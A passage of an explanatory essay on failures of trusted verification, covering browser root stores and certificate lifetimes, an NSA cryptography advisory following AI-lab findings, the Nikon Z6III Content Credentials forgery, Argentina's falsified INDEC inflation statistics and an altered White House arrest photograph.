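This policing adds to the power of the few companies that run root stores. A website whose certificate fails in Chrome loses most of its visitors, so Google can effectively end an authority's business with websites. Google also competes with the authorities it judges. According to Unmitigated Risk, Google's own authority had issued 8.9% of the certificates that were unexpired in September 2025, and Microsoft's had issued 3.5%. Either company could gain customers by removing a rival.

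This power has some limits. Much of the evidence is public, and Google's own certificate authority needs the approval of Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft. The browser makers also reach different decisions, as they did about Fina. But a company that Google removes can appeal only to Google.

In the European Union's alternative, national supervisors approve certificate providers and enter them in an official trusted list, and a 2024 revision of the EU's eIDAS regulation obliges browsers to recognise these providers' website certificates. The appeal is that public bodies with legal duties decide who belongs on the list, and an authority can challenge their decisions in court. The extent of the browsers' obligation is disputed. Unmitigated Risk argues that it forces browsers to trust weak authorities, while browser makers have tried to keep this recognition separate from the ordinary check of a website's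 name. In September 2025, no major browser used the list for that check.

Fina weakens the European side's case, because it was on the list of providers approved to issue such certificates. In the blog's view, the auditors who assess providers for the EU are often general computer auditors who know little about certificates. One case does not prove that official lists are worse, and Microsoft had accepted Fina too. But the three browser makers that did not accept it had protected their users before anyone knew about the false certificates, and a legal duty to follow the European list for all connections would have removed that protection.

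### Shorter certificate lifetimes

A false certificate that nobody notices remains usable until it expires. In April 2025 the authorities and browser makers agreed to reduce the maximum lifetime in stages:

| From | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

The three Fina certificates that were still valid in September 2025 each had a lifetime of one year. Under a 47-day limit, the one issued on 24 May would have expired on 10 July, and the one issued on 18 July would have expired on the day of Zhang's report. The one issued on 26 August would still have been valid. Under a seven-day limit, all three would have expired before the report. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, already limits its certificates for numeric addresses to about six days.

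Expiry requires no decision and works even if the browser never checks whether a certificate has been revoked. But it doesn't limit the total harm an authority can do, only the harm from each certificate, because the authority can issue another one, as Fina did eleven times.

Short lifetimes also leave website owners less time to fix faults. Ristić (2026), in *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates*, calculates that an owner who replaces a 47-day certificate after 30 days has about two weeks to repair a failed renewal. An owner who replaces a seven-day certificate after four days has three days, and a weekend may use up most of them. Renewal therefore has to be automatic, and a fault in the automatic system could take many websites offline at once.

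Apple has announced a seven-day limit for the next generation of certificates, called Merkle Tree Certificates, which combine the certificate with the log. The authority adds each certificate to a Merkle tree and signs the root instead of signing every certificate separately. The website then presents an inclusion proof, which shows that its certificate is in the tree. A certificate missing from the tree has no such proof, so an authority could no longer log a certificate after issuing it or skip logging altogether, though someone would still have to read the entries to find certificates that should not have been issued.

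The new design also saves space. Signatures that can withstand a quantum computer are large. One common type typically takes 2,420 bytes, while an inclusion proof for a list of a billion entries takes 960. When Ristić wrote in September 2026, Google planned to have these certificates in general use by the end of 2027. In December, Google said that authorities should be able to offer them early in 2027.

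### Weaknesses in the algorithms themselves

All certificate authorities depend on a small number of signature algorithms. Every browser contains the root authorities' public keys, so anyone who found a practical way to calculate a private key from a public key could sign as an authority without breaking into its network or deceiving its staff. This would compromise many authorities at once, so removing a single one would not help.

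On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The NSA said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government.

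According to the statement, the weaknesses have always existed, pose no immediate threat to the public, and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards institute. They are also unrelated to papers that Anthropic had just published on lattices, the mathematics behind some of those standards. Both companies have restricted access to the findings and will move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

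The statement does not name the affected algorithms, describe the methods or give exact dates of discovery. It also leaves open whether the two companies found the same weakness and how much time and computing power an attack would take. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’* that neither the companies nor the government has said whether the discoveries only weaken the algorithms or break them completely.

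The NSA's warning contains clues to which algorithms are involved. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, a commentary written the same day, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) notes that the agency asked organisations to list their uses of nearly all elliptic curves except two of the larger ones. Elliptic curves are the basis of many modern signatures and key exchanges. The agency did not list RSA, an older method, among its concerns. Valsorda infers that 256-bit curves, including the very common P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than people believed.

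A day later, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting authorities' keys that use P-256. Websites whose certificates depend on such a key will need new certificates. Google mentions "increased urgency" but does not connect the change to the AI companies' findings, so its decision is consistent with Valsorda's reading but does not confirm it.

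If the reading is right, the danger lasts until browsers stop accepting the last weak key, because an attacker needs only one. The logs might not reveal an attack either. Their original standard lets them use P-256 or RSA to sign their promises to record certificates, and an attacker who could forge both those promises and the authority's signature could make a certificate that browsers accept but no log contains.

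The companies withhold the details to give defenders time before attackers can work out the method. Outsiders therefore have to take the reassurance on trust, and Johnson describes a week of increasingly alarming rumours in the absence of details. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, quotes Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying that the discovery is new and valid and that there is no immediate threat. But the agency learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA. The British deadline for moving the most important systems is still the end of 2030.

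## Nikon in 2025 and the camera that signed pictures it had not taken

Some cameras now attach Content Credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and edits, to the pictures they take. These records use the same kinds of keys and certificates as secure websites. In September 2025 a photographer got a Nikon Z6III to put a valid signature on a picture it had not taken. Nikon suspended its signing service within days and then revoked every certificate it had issued for the camera. In 2026 the service was still suspended, and an Adobe verification tool still accepted one of the forgeries.

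### How a camera signs a picture

The standard for Content Credentials comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Nikon (2025) and C2PA's *FAQs* describe a procedure with four main steps:

1. The photographer requests a certificate through Nikon's online service, Nikon Imaging Cloud, and loads it onto the camera, which holds the matching private key.
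2. When the photographer takes a picture, the camera computes a fingerprint of it with a hash function and puts this in a record, along with details of the equipment.
3. The camera signs the record with its private key and attaches it to the picture. It can do this without an internet connection.
4. Anyone who wants to check the picture opens it in a verifier. This program recomputes the fingerprint, checks the signature and follows the certificate to an authority on a list of accepted signers.

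The fingerprint does not always cover the whole file, because the standard lets makers exclude parts. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) changed the location stored in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone, and a verifier displayed the false location without a warning.

The list of accepted signers works like a browser's root store, so the authorities on it are trust anchors. The verifier also has to assume that the camera signs only what its own sensor recorded. *Lessons learnt from the C2PA debacle*, from heise online, describes the camera as the first link in the chain, which people have to trust. Even a camera that works perfectly proves only where a picture came from. The photographer may have staged the scene, and a government office can publish a doctored picture without any credential.

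### Two cameras and a lens cap

The Z6III became the first Nikon camera to offer Content Credentials on 27 August 2025, when Nikon added them in firmware version 2.00. Nikon aimed the service mainly at news organisations and at creators who need people to trust their work, although it still classed the function as a beta.

Adam Horshack, a photographer who also writes software, looked for ways the function might fail. He announced a flaw on 3 September, a week after the release, posting as snapsy in *Z6III Firmware 2.00 now available* (2025).

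The flaw was in the multiple-exposure function, which blends several pictures into one. For the first picture, the photographer can choose an existing file on the memory card, as long as it is a raw file (the sensor's unprocessed data) in the Z6III's format. But the camera did not check whether it had taken that picture itself.

Horshack owned two Z6IIIs and had loaded a certificate onto only one. According to his report, printed in Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III*, he used the camera without a certificate to photograph a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack". He then moved the memory card to the one with the certificate, selected this picture as the first frame of a multiple exposure, and took the second with the lens cap on.

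He had set the camera to keep the lighter of the two pictures' values at each point. Because the second picture was black, the blend looked the same as the first. The camera signed the blend, and the online verifier of the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that promotes the standard, accepted the signature.

Horshack stressed that he had not broken the cryptography. The signature correctly showed that the camera had produced the file. Users would naturally take it to mean that the camera had also photographed the scene, which was false because one of the inputs came from elsewhere.

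Nikon had considered similar problems. In its announcement, it mentioned restrictions on shooting while the function is on and said that the camera adds no provenance record to pictures edited in it. Nikon apparently treated a multiple exposure as shooting rather than editing. Horshack told DPReview, a photography site, that he had expected Nikon to refuse to sign such pictures. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* suggests this as one remedy. Another would be to reject any first exposure that lacks its own credential.

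The signed record could also have shown that the picture was a blend, since the C2PA standard allows a record to list the files used in a composite picture. According to DPReview's *Overlay oversight* (2025), the record did not mention a multiple exposure, although the picture's ordinary metadata did.

This first forgery was still a photograph of a screen, which the certified camera could have taken directly. heise online argues that such pictures are a smaller threat than people often claim, because a credible news photograph also needs a plausible photographer, place and time. But Horshack soon eliminated the need for a screen by writing a program that converts an ordinary image file into Nikon's raw format. He used it to have the camera sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. The colours were wrong only because he had not yet written the full colour conversion.

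### What the revocation did to honest photographers

Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September. By the next day it had suspended the service, as Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025) reported. Later that month it told registered users by email that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice* reproduces the email, in which Nikon warned that credentials already attached to pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance".

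The revocation covered genuine pictures as well as forged ones. Suppose a press photographer had used the function at a demonstration on 30 August. The picture and its signature would be unchanged, but a verifier that checked for revocation would now reject them, just as it would reject the flying pug. The photographer might even be worse off than with no credential, because an editor could take the failed check as a sign of tampering.

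The photographer could not get the proof back either. heise online quotes the photography writer Michael J. Hußmann, who points out that the camera can document a picture's origin only when it saves the file. A signature added later would show only that the file existed by then. The photographer could still rely on the raw file, other frames from the same event or a reputation for honesty, as photographers did before Content Credentials.

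A narrower revocation would have been hard to justify. Nikon could have cancelled only Horshack's certificate, but anyone else with a certified camera might have used the same trick. It could not have spared certificates from an earlier period, because the flaw had been there since the first one. Nikon might have tried to spare single exposures by using the ordinary metadata to identify them, but it was unclear whether a forger could change that metadata. Horshack thought most of the fields could be edited without damaging the credential, but when DPReview tried to edit a few, Adobe's verifier no longer found a credential in the file.

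Nobody could count the forgeries, because a camera can sign a picture offline without leaving a record anywhere else, whereas website certificates normally appear in public logs. heise online thought the damage was probably minor, since few people used Content Credentials yet. That is plausible, but it is an estimate based on the system's small size, not on a search for forged pictures.

### Why forged pictures still passed

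The suspension stopped Nikon from issuing new certificates but did not disable those already in cameras. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*, a camera deleted its certificate when it next connected to Nikon Imaging Cloud. It could keep signing until then, so a forger had a reason to stay disconnected, though honest owners would probably connect eventually.

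Revocation was supposed to deal with those cameras, but it protects only people whose software checks for it. The common software for verifying Content Credentials could do this, but did not by default. PetaPixel reports that Horshack's forgeries passed unless someone switched the check on. Nikon did not control this software. Horshack asked the developers of one open-source tool to turn the check on by default.

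Some tools still did not check for revoked certificates in 2026. Golaszewski and colleagues put one of Horshack's signed AI pictures through two verifiers that C2PA lists as conforming to its standard. Adobe's reported the signature as valid and Verifieddit reported it as invalid. Neither mentioned that Horshack's certificate had been revoked, so a user would not have known which to believe. The researchers date the revocation to November 2025. PetaPixel's account implies that it had taken effect by September, but Adobe's tool missed it whichever date is right.

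The standard makes this check optional, partly to protect privacy. An online check goes to a status server like DigiNotar's, whose operator can learn who is viewing a picture and which camera took it. Golaszewski and colleagues object that the standard forbids a more private method, in which the verifier downloads the whole list of revoked certificates and searches it on the user's machine.

C2PA also has a technical reason for doing without online checks. A separate time-stamping service can confirm when a signature was made, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* explains that this lets a verifier accept a signature made while the certificate was valid, even if the certificate has since expired or been revoked. This works well when a thief steals a key on a known date, because pictures signed before then can still be verified, but it does not help with a flaw that was present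 from the start, since Horshack's camera had a valid certificate when it signed the forgeries.

A camera or editing program can also attach a report of the certificate's status to the picture. Verifier code published by Google (2026) reads this report if there is one. If there isn't, the code does not look up the status online, and records that it skipped the check. A report from before the revocation would presumably list the certificate as good, so it would not expose a forgery from the first week of September.

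Some genuine files fail verification. Golaszewski and colleagues describe a picture from a pilot project by Arizona's secretary of state that passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. They blame such failures partly on expired certificates.

A more forceful step would have been to remove the authority behind Nikon's certificates from the list of accepted signers, as browser makers did with DigiNotar. Verifiers would then also have stopped accepting certificates from any other customers the authority had. Removal works even in a verifier that never checks for revocation, if its list is up to date.

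### What had changed by 2026

Z System User's *Content Inauthentication*, a commentary on a site for Nikon owners, predicted a fix "probably soon". Almost a year later, on 25 August 2026, Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* reported that the service was still disabled.

C2PA has changed its rules for signers, though the change began before the Nikon case. C2PA (2025) acknowledges that until recently the coalition maintained an unofficial list of accepted signers internally. The new official list is part of a conformance programme, which has a public policy for certificate authorities and two levels of assurance for products. Under the new rules, a maker must have its product evaluated to get a certificate.

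How much the evaluation involves is disputed. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) explains that makers would at first declare their own compliance, because audits were complex and the organisers wanted to start quickly. Golaszewski and colleagues found that certification still relied largely on such declarations, with no examination of how the product worked or of its source code. A declaration would not have caught Nikon's mistake if Nikon did not know about it. heise online proposed that the coalition's members test one another's firmware before release, even if this delays new cameras.

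C2PA froze the old list on 1 January 2026, ending new entries and updates. Existing certificates stay valid until they expire, and pictures signed before a certificate expires remain valid under the old rules. Taken literally, a ban on updates would also prevent C2PA from removing an authority that later proved unreliable. Verifiers may still use the old list if they tell users which list a signature depends on. The Content Authenticity Initiative's verifier had not yet moved to the new list when the group described the freeze.

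The technical standard has changed less. Golaszewski and colleagues say that version 2.3, from January 2026, includes some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, from April, addresses none of their remaining concerns. Checking for revocation is still optional.

### One faulty camera or a wider weakness

Defenders of the standard can reply that the flaw lay in one maker's beta software. An outsider found it within a week and published it the same day, and Nikon suspended the service about two days later. That was far quicker than in the Fina case. Horshack himself said Nikon had done "everything they possibly could". C2PA maintains that faking a credential would require breaking current cryptographic standards, which it calls "an infeasible task with today's technology".

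The reply is fair to Nikon, but C2PA's claim is too strong, because Horshack made a false credential without breaking any cryptography. Credit for the quick discovery also belongs more to one determined owner with two cameras than to any test the standard required.

Google's implementation has also failed. Buchanan (2026), in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, published an AI-generated picture that a verifier presented as an unedited photograph from the Pixel Camera app, which holds the higher of C2PA's two assurance levels. Buchanan argues that someone who gains full control of an Android phone can make such an app sign any file, and that updates cannot repair the hardware weaknesses in existing phones.

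The two flaws are different, and a firmware update could probably correct Nikon's, but they share a difficulty that certificate authorities mostly do not have. An authority keeps its signing key away from attackers, while a camera maker gives the key to every customer, and the customer may be the forger. A reader made a similar point in a comment on Schneier's *Nikon Image Authentication System Cracked* (2011), a post about an earlier Nikon system, arguing that only a full hardware security module in the camera would be really effective. Even that would not have stopped Horshack, who, like DigiNotar's intruder, did not need to steal a key.

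Some makers now also check what is in front of the lens. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, as offered in December 2026, can test whether the subject was three-dimensional or a flat image on a screen. This should make it harder to pass off a photograph of a screen as a real scene. But anyone relying on the result still has to trust the camera's measurements and Sony's analysis of them.

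## Argentina's falsified inflation figures, 2007 to 2015

From early 2007 until December 2015, the Argentine government published figures from its national statistics institute, INDEC, that understated inflation by an average of about 10 percentage points a year, judging by independent estimates. The false figures began after the government dismissed the statistician who ran the consumer price index, which measures the prices households pay. INDEC's staff began protesting publicly that same month, so the deception was never much of a secret. It lasted almost nine years because only the government could replace INDEC's managers, and the government wanted the false figures.

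### How the government took over INDEC

*Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics* (Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia, 2016) includes a chronology compiled from newspapers and other sources. Inflation had reached 12.3% in 2005. During 2006 the government controlled some prices and organised boycotts of retailers. It also pressed INDEC's staff to reveal which shops they took prices from, to give less weight automatically to products with high inflation, and to use a product's controlled price even where the shop did not have it for sale. Guillermo Moreno, the secretary of interior commerce, also tried to obtain price records that were protected by confidentiality law.

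Some of these requests could pass for technical choices, since statisticians disagree about how to treat substitutions. The economist Ricardo Reis writes in a comment published with the paper that politicians offered a range of methods tend to treat it as a menu.

Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the price index, says she refused to manipulate the data. In January 2007 Moreno's assistant, Beatriz Paglieri, arrived at INDEC, officially to spend a month checking the latest estimates. INDEC suspended Bevacqua that month and dismissed her in February, and Paglieri took her place. Reported monthly inflation fell from 1.1% in January to 0.4% in February. Over a full year, these rates would amount to 14% and 5%.

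INDEC then stopped publishing several of the detailed series behind the index and announced changes to its methods without disclosing what they were. Both made its work much harder to check. In May 2007 a federal prosecutor reported serious irregularities. In July INDEC dismissed the head of its household survey, and in September it altered Mendoza province's inflation rate before publication.

### What the false figures were worth

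Argentina had about $50 billion of inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with the price index. If prices rise by 20% in a year, a bond with a face value of 100 pesos should repay 120, but if the official figure is 10%, it repays 110. Stefan Nagel, the paper's other commentator, estimates that a ten-point understatement saved the government about $5 billion a year in principal and $500 million in interest. According to GlobalMarkets' 2011 article *ARGENTINA*, Bevacqua recalled an official saying the aim was to short-change foreign bondholders.

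Much of this gain was illusory, because the state's own pension funds came to hold most of the bonds. Investors also noticed quickly, so the bonds fell in price and the government had to offer much higher interest on new debt, including 15% on bonds it sold to Venezuela in 2008.

Bevacqua thinks the main motive was the 2007 presidential election, in which Cristina Fernández de Kirchner succeeded her husband. The economist Alberto Cavallo suspects that the government wanted to hide what it thought was a temporary rise in inflation, and then found it harder and harder to admit the lie. An admission would also have invited lawsuits from bondholders.

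### Fines for rival measurers

The director of one consultancy told GlobalMarkets that before 2007 nobody paid consultancies for inflation estimates, because everyone trusted the official ones. After INDEC's figures lost credibility, many private economists began publishing their own estimates, and Bevacqua started an index using INDEC's old method.

In February 2011 Moreno wrote to more than half a dozen consultancies and gave them 48 hours to explain their methods. He accused them of breaking a truth-in-advertising law by selling false information. INDEC reviewed its competitors' replies, even though its own figures were in dispute. Bevacqua and at least one consultancy that had replied were each fined about 500,000 pesos, and those that did not reply also risked a fine. A table in the first draft of *Learning from Potentially-Biased Statistics* (Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia, 2016)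 marks ten firms as fined. One firm stopped publishing its estimates in March, citing "unjust persecution". A judge rejected the fines in May, but in September the government threatened the economists with criminal prosecution.

The rival figures that lasted came mostly from people the government could not easily punish. Opposition members of Congress, who were immune from prosecution, published a monthly average of the private estimates from May 2011. An American company, PriceStats, calculated an index from online prices, and *The Economist* began printing it in place of the official figure in February 2012. Provincial governments had their own statistics offices but depended on federal money. Cision's *Argentina’s inflation deception*, an opinion piece by Cavallo, reports that seven provinces announced they would stop publishing their indices.

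In 2009 the president appointed a commission of five public universities to examine INDEC. The commission finished its report in July 2010, but the government ignored it and did not publish it. Four of the universities kept their findings private for fear of losing funds. The University of Buenos Aires published its part, which concluded that the price index was not trustworthy. It found, among other oddities, that INDEC's wage index rose by 80% between March 2007 and April 2010 while its price index rose by 28%, although productivity had not grown enough to explain such a rise in real wages.

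Other parts of the state had also stopped relying on the official figure. In February 2011, when official inflation was 10%, the education ministry agreed to raise teachers' pay by 30%.

None of this could remove INDEC's managers. The International Monetary Fund censured Argentina in February 2013 for the poor quality of its statistics. In January 2014 the government introduced a new index, which at first resembled the private estimates but diverged from them again within months. The falsification ended only after voters elected an opposition president, Mauricio Macri. In December 2015 INDEC's new director, Jorge Todesca, compared the institute to "scorched earth" and suspended the index. Bevacqua returned as technical director and announced that a replacement would take eight months, so Argentina had no national price index for a time. She lost her job again in February 2016.

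### An index from supermarket websites

Cavallo (2013), in *Online and official price indexes*, measured Argentine inflation independently of INDEC. From October 2007 to March 2011, a program visited the website of the country's largest supermarket chain every day and recorded the price of every product on sale, about 11,600 on average. The government could not interfere with the collection because the program worked remotely.

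The calculation followed official practice as closely as possible:

1. For each product, the program compared the day's price with the previous day's.
2. Within each category, such as milk, it took the geometric mean of these changes. If one of three kinds of milk rises by 6% and the others stay the same, the category rises by the cube root of 1.06, or about 2%.
3. It multiplied the daily changes together to get an index for each category.
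4. It combined the categories using INDEC's own weights for their share of household spending.

Cavallo compared the result with the official figures for the same kinds of goods (food, drinks and household products). The online index showed average annual inflation of 20.14%, against 8.38% in the official figures. Over the whole period, online prices more than doubled, while the official index rose by 35%.

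A difference of this kind could simply mean that online prices rise faster than others. To test this, Cavallo applied almost the same method to supermarkets in four other countries:

| Country | Online inflation, yearly average | Official inflation, yearly average | Correlation of the yearly rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 20.14% | 8.38% | 0.84 |
| Brazil | 4.72% | 5.91% | 0.09 |
| Chile | 3.00% | 3.19% | 0.97 |
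| Colombia | 4.88% | 3.73% | 0.89 |
| Venezuela | 27.43% | 29.38% | −0.08 |

In the four comparison countries the averages differ by at most two percentage points, while in Argentina they differ by almost twelve. The last column shows how closely the two series rise and fall together, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none. The match is good in Chile and Colombia but absent in Brazil and Venezuela. An online index from one supermarket can therefore be a poor guide to when inflation rises and falls and still get the average level about right over several years, which is all the case against INDEC requires.

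The comparison does not rule out that this Argentine supermarket was unusual, but prices also rose much faster than INDEC reported at a second, online-only shop with richer customers, and among the 597 products that had been under price controls at some point. For a basket of 45 basic foods, which INDEC used to measure extreme poverty, the online index rose by 91% and the official one by 31%. Cavallo also built an index using only the product with the lowest inflation in each narrow group. Nobody could have picked those products in advance, yet the index's annual inflation was still often twice the official rate.

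The official inflation figures rose and fell with the online ones, but by less. An index that counted a third of each day's online inflation closely matched them. Cavallo infers that someone probably altered the final totals, which only a handful of people saw, rather than thousands of individual prices. The data fit this explanation but cannot prove it.

The false index distorted other statistics too. Using online food prices, Cavallo estimated that 25.9% of Argentines were poor in early 2011, when the official figure was 9.9%. If he was right about prices, economic growth in the year to March 2011 was closer to 0.5% than to the official 10%.

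Cavallo had an interest in the subject, since he later co-founded PriceStats, but other economists got similar results with different data and methods. Cavallo's public website for Argentine inflation continued after the falsification ended and, according to *Real Inflation Argentina* (2017), its index closed only in February 2018.

### How to learn from a figure known to be false

In a monthly survey, households' expectations of inflation soon diverged from the official figure and settled near the private estimates. Cavallo and colleagues argue that a sensible person would still not ignore INDEC's figures. A figure that is always 10 points too low is informative, because the reader can add the 10 points back.

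Their model is Bayesian, which means that people combine what they already believe with new evidence and give each piece more weight the more precise they think it is. In the paper's notation,

π₁ = (1 − ω₁ − ω₂) π₀ + ω₁ u + ω₂ (o − b₀)

where π₀ is the reader's earlier estimate of inflation, u the unofficial figure, o the official one, b₀ the bias the reader expects in it, and π₁ the new estimate. The two ω are weights.

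Suppose that a reader's own shopping suggests inflation of 25%, a private index shows 24% and INDEC reports 10%. The reader believes that INDEC's figures are 10 points too low, so b₀ is −10 and the official 10% counts as 20%. Suppose also that each of the three figures has a typical error of 2 points, and that the reader's idea of the bias does too. The corrected official figure then has two sources of error, so it gets half the weight of the others, and the new estimate is

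0.4 × 25 + 0.4 × 24 + 0.2 × 20 = 23.6%.

The model also describes how people come to suspect a lie. Suppose a reader trusts INDEC and expects inflation of 20%, then sees 20% in a private index but 10% in the official one. With the same typical errors, this reader would lower the estimate of inflation only to 18% and would now think the official figure about 4 points too low. More months of the same gap would strengthen the suspicion.

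### The survey experiment of December 2012

To test the model, Cavallo and colleagues added an experiment to an online opinion poll with 3,138 respondents. A control group received no information. Each of six other groups read that inflation over the past year had been about 10%, 20% or 30%, according to either an official or an unofficial indicator. All respondents then estimated the past year's inflation.

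All six messages were true in a sense. INDEC's price index showed about 10%, its price measure for the whole economy about 20%, and its wage index about 30%. Unofficial estimates also existed near each level, the lowest from a think tank close to the government.

The average answers were:

| Inflation rate in the message | From an official source | From an unofficial source |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.55% | 26.37% |
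| 20% | 33.58% | 28.89% |
| 30% | 42.10% | 34.78% |

The control group's average was 28.31%. People who read a higher official figure gave higher answers, so they did not ignore INDEC. But the same number led to a higher answer when it came from the government, so they did not take official figures at face value. An official 10% had nearly the same effect as an unofficial 20%, and an official 20% nearly the same as an unofficial 30%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

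Some of the reaction was probably not learning, because people who have just read a number tend to give an answer close to it. The researchers' earlier work suggests that only about half of the reaction in such experiments is genuine learning. However, this tendency cannot easily explain why an official 10% led to higher answers than an unofficial 10%. Nagel raises the more difficult objection that the messages did not name the indicator. Respondents presumably took every official figure for the price index, but anyone who guessed that 30% was wage growth would have read the message differently.

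Reis adds that the data are consistent with a ten-point correction but do not prove that people made one. They might have multiplied the official figure instead, which would fit Cavallo's finding that INDEC reported about a third of true inflation. The sample also favoured sceptics. Only 24% of respondents had voted for Fernández de Kirchner in 2011, compared with 54% of voters nationally, and 61% had a college degree, compared with 16% of the population.

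Respondents also reacted more strongly to high figures than to low ones. Compared with people who read an unofficial figure of 20%, those who read 10% gave answers 2.52 points lower, and those who read 30% gave answers 5.89 points higher. If the two effects were really equal in size, chance would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time (p = 0.072). This narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold, so the asymmetry is likely but not certain.

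The household survey supports the same conclusion. Between September 2008 and July 2009, unofficial inflation fell by 13 points, but expectations fell by only 7. Cavallo and colleagues suggest that the falsification may have caused this smaller fall in expectations, because people had learned to suspect any low figure, even one from a private source. If so, the government had made accurate reports of lower inflation harder to believe. But there is no such experiment from before 2007 for comparison, and Reis points out that people may simply pay more attention to inflation when it threatens their income.

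### When people cannot correct the figure

Argentines could correct the official figure because its error was fairly steady, they learned something about prices from their own shopping, and rival figures were available. People faced with other false statistics may lack some or all of these advantages.

The official figure is of little use if the size of its error changes unpredictably. In the first example above, if the reader's estimate of the bias had a typical error of 10 points instead of 2, the weight of the official figure would fall from 20% to about 2%. The first draft notes that people would be less well informed if they were unsure how the figure was manipulated, and that they would ignore a figure that was pure noise. A government that wanted to confuse the public as well as reassure it would do better to vary how it falsified the figure.

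Without rival figures, people have to rely on memory. Suppose the trusting reader in the second example has no private index and remembers prices only vaguely, with a typical error of 10 points. After seeing the official 10%, this reader would estimate inflation at 10.7% and hardly suspect INDEC. The fines and threats against private economists were therefore more dangerous than the false index alone.

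Remembered prices were a poor guide to inflation. *Inflation Expectations, Learning and Supermarket Prices* reports earlier survey experiments by the same researchers, in which people relied heavily on remembered prices even when they had better information. In 2013 the researchers questioned shoppers outside supermarkets in Buenos Aires. The prices of price-controlled products had risen by 1.9% on average in a year and those of other products by 21.7%, but the shoppers remembered similar increases for both, and greatly overestimated how much prices had risen. People could learn from shopping that inflation was high, but they probably learned more about the actual rate from the rival indices.

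An accident in Ecuador suggests how people respond to false inflation figures when they have no reason to suspect them. A software error there made the published inflation rate wrong for fourteen months. *Public Information and Inflation Expectations* (Carrillo and Emran, 2012) found that the published figure played an important role in what households expected during that period. Unlike Argentines, Ecuadorians had presumably not been warned by dismissals and protests.

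Households can hardly check many statistics against their own experience. They can't judge the growth of the whole economy from their shopping, for example, and Cavallo and colleagues report that INDEC falsified the growth figure too, partly to avoid payments on bonds linked to growth. In April 2014 the government announced that it would stop publishing the official poverty rate, which left no official figure to correct.

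Even in Argentina, the corrections did not prevent all the harm. They were right only on average, and individual estimates varied widely. Drenik and Perez (2020) found in *Price setting under uncertainty about inflation* that prices became more dispersed during the manipulation, as one would expect if firms were less sure what to charge. In their model, this significantly reduces welfare. Bondholders gained nothing by knowing the true rate, because their contracts paid according to the official one.

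### Dismissal without proof of falsification

On 1 August 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after the bureau reported weak job growth and lowered its figures for the previous two months by 258,000 jobs. Trump called the figures rigged but gave no evidence. Such revisions are routine, because some employers respond late. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same post in his first term, objected that the commissioner sees the figures only after the staff have completed them.

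McEntarfer's deputy took over as acting head. Trump nominated E. J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation and a critic of the bureau, but the White House withdrew the nomination at the end of September.

The American dismissal clearly resembles Bevacqua's, and a government that can remove a statistician over an unwelcome figure puts pressure on every successor. But the American dismissal did not prove that the country's figures were false before or after it. The evidence in Argentina was much stronger. Staff described the manipulation, INDEC hid its methods, and its index diverged from all the independent ones in the month of the takeover. Outsiders can look for the same signs in the United States, where private companies also publish estimates of employment and prices.

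Unfounded suspicion also does harm, because people correct for a bias that does not exist. Cavallo and colleagues cite an American survey from before 2015 in which 32% of respondents did not trust the official inflation figures. This group expected inflation of 6.36% on average, compared with 4.22% among the other respondents.

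## The altered arrest photograph posted by the White House

On 22 January 2026 the White House posted a photograph on X of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer in Minnesota, altered to show her weeping. About half an hour earlier the Homeland Security secretary had posted a version in which she looks calm. The altered picture did come from the White House, so a check of its source would have found nothing wrong. Journalists who tested the picture itself with Google's watermark detector got contradictory results.

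### The two versions

Federal agents arrested Levy Armstrong over a protest four days earlier at a church in St Paul, where an official of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) serves as a pastor. Secretary Kristi Noem's account posted the first version of the photograph that morning. According to CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*, Vice President JD Vance reposted the White House's version, whose caption called Levy Armstrong a "far-left agitator". EFF, a digital rights group, says the alteration also darkened her skin.

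The White House did not disclose the change. NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* describes the picture as highly realistic and says the alteration was noticeable only when compared with the other version. Many X users immediately suspected that the picture had been altered, but they could prove it only because another part of the government had just published the original. Without Noem's post, the first evidence against an official photograph would have been a statement from Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who was there and says she was calm.

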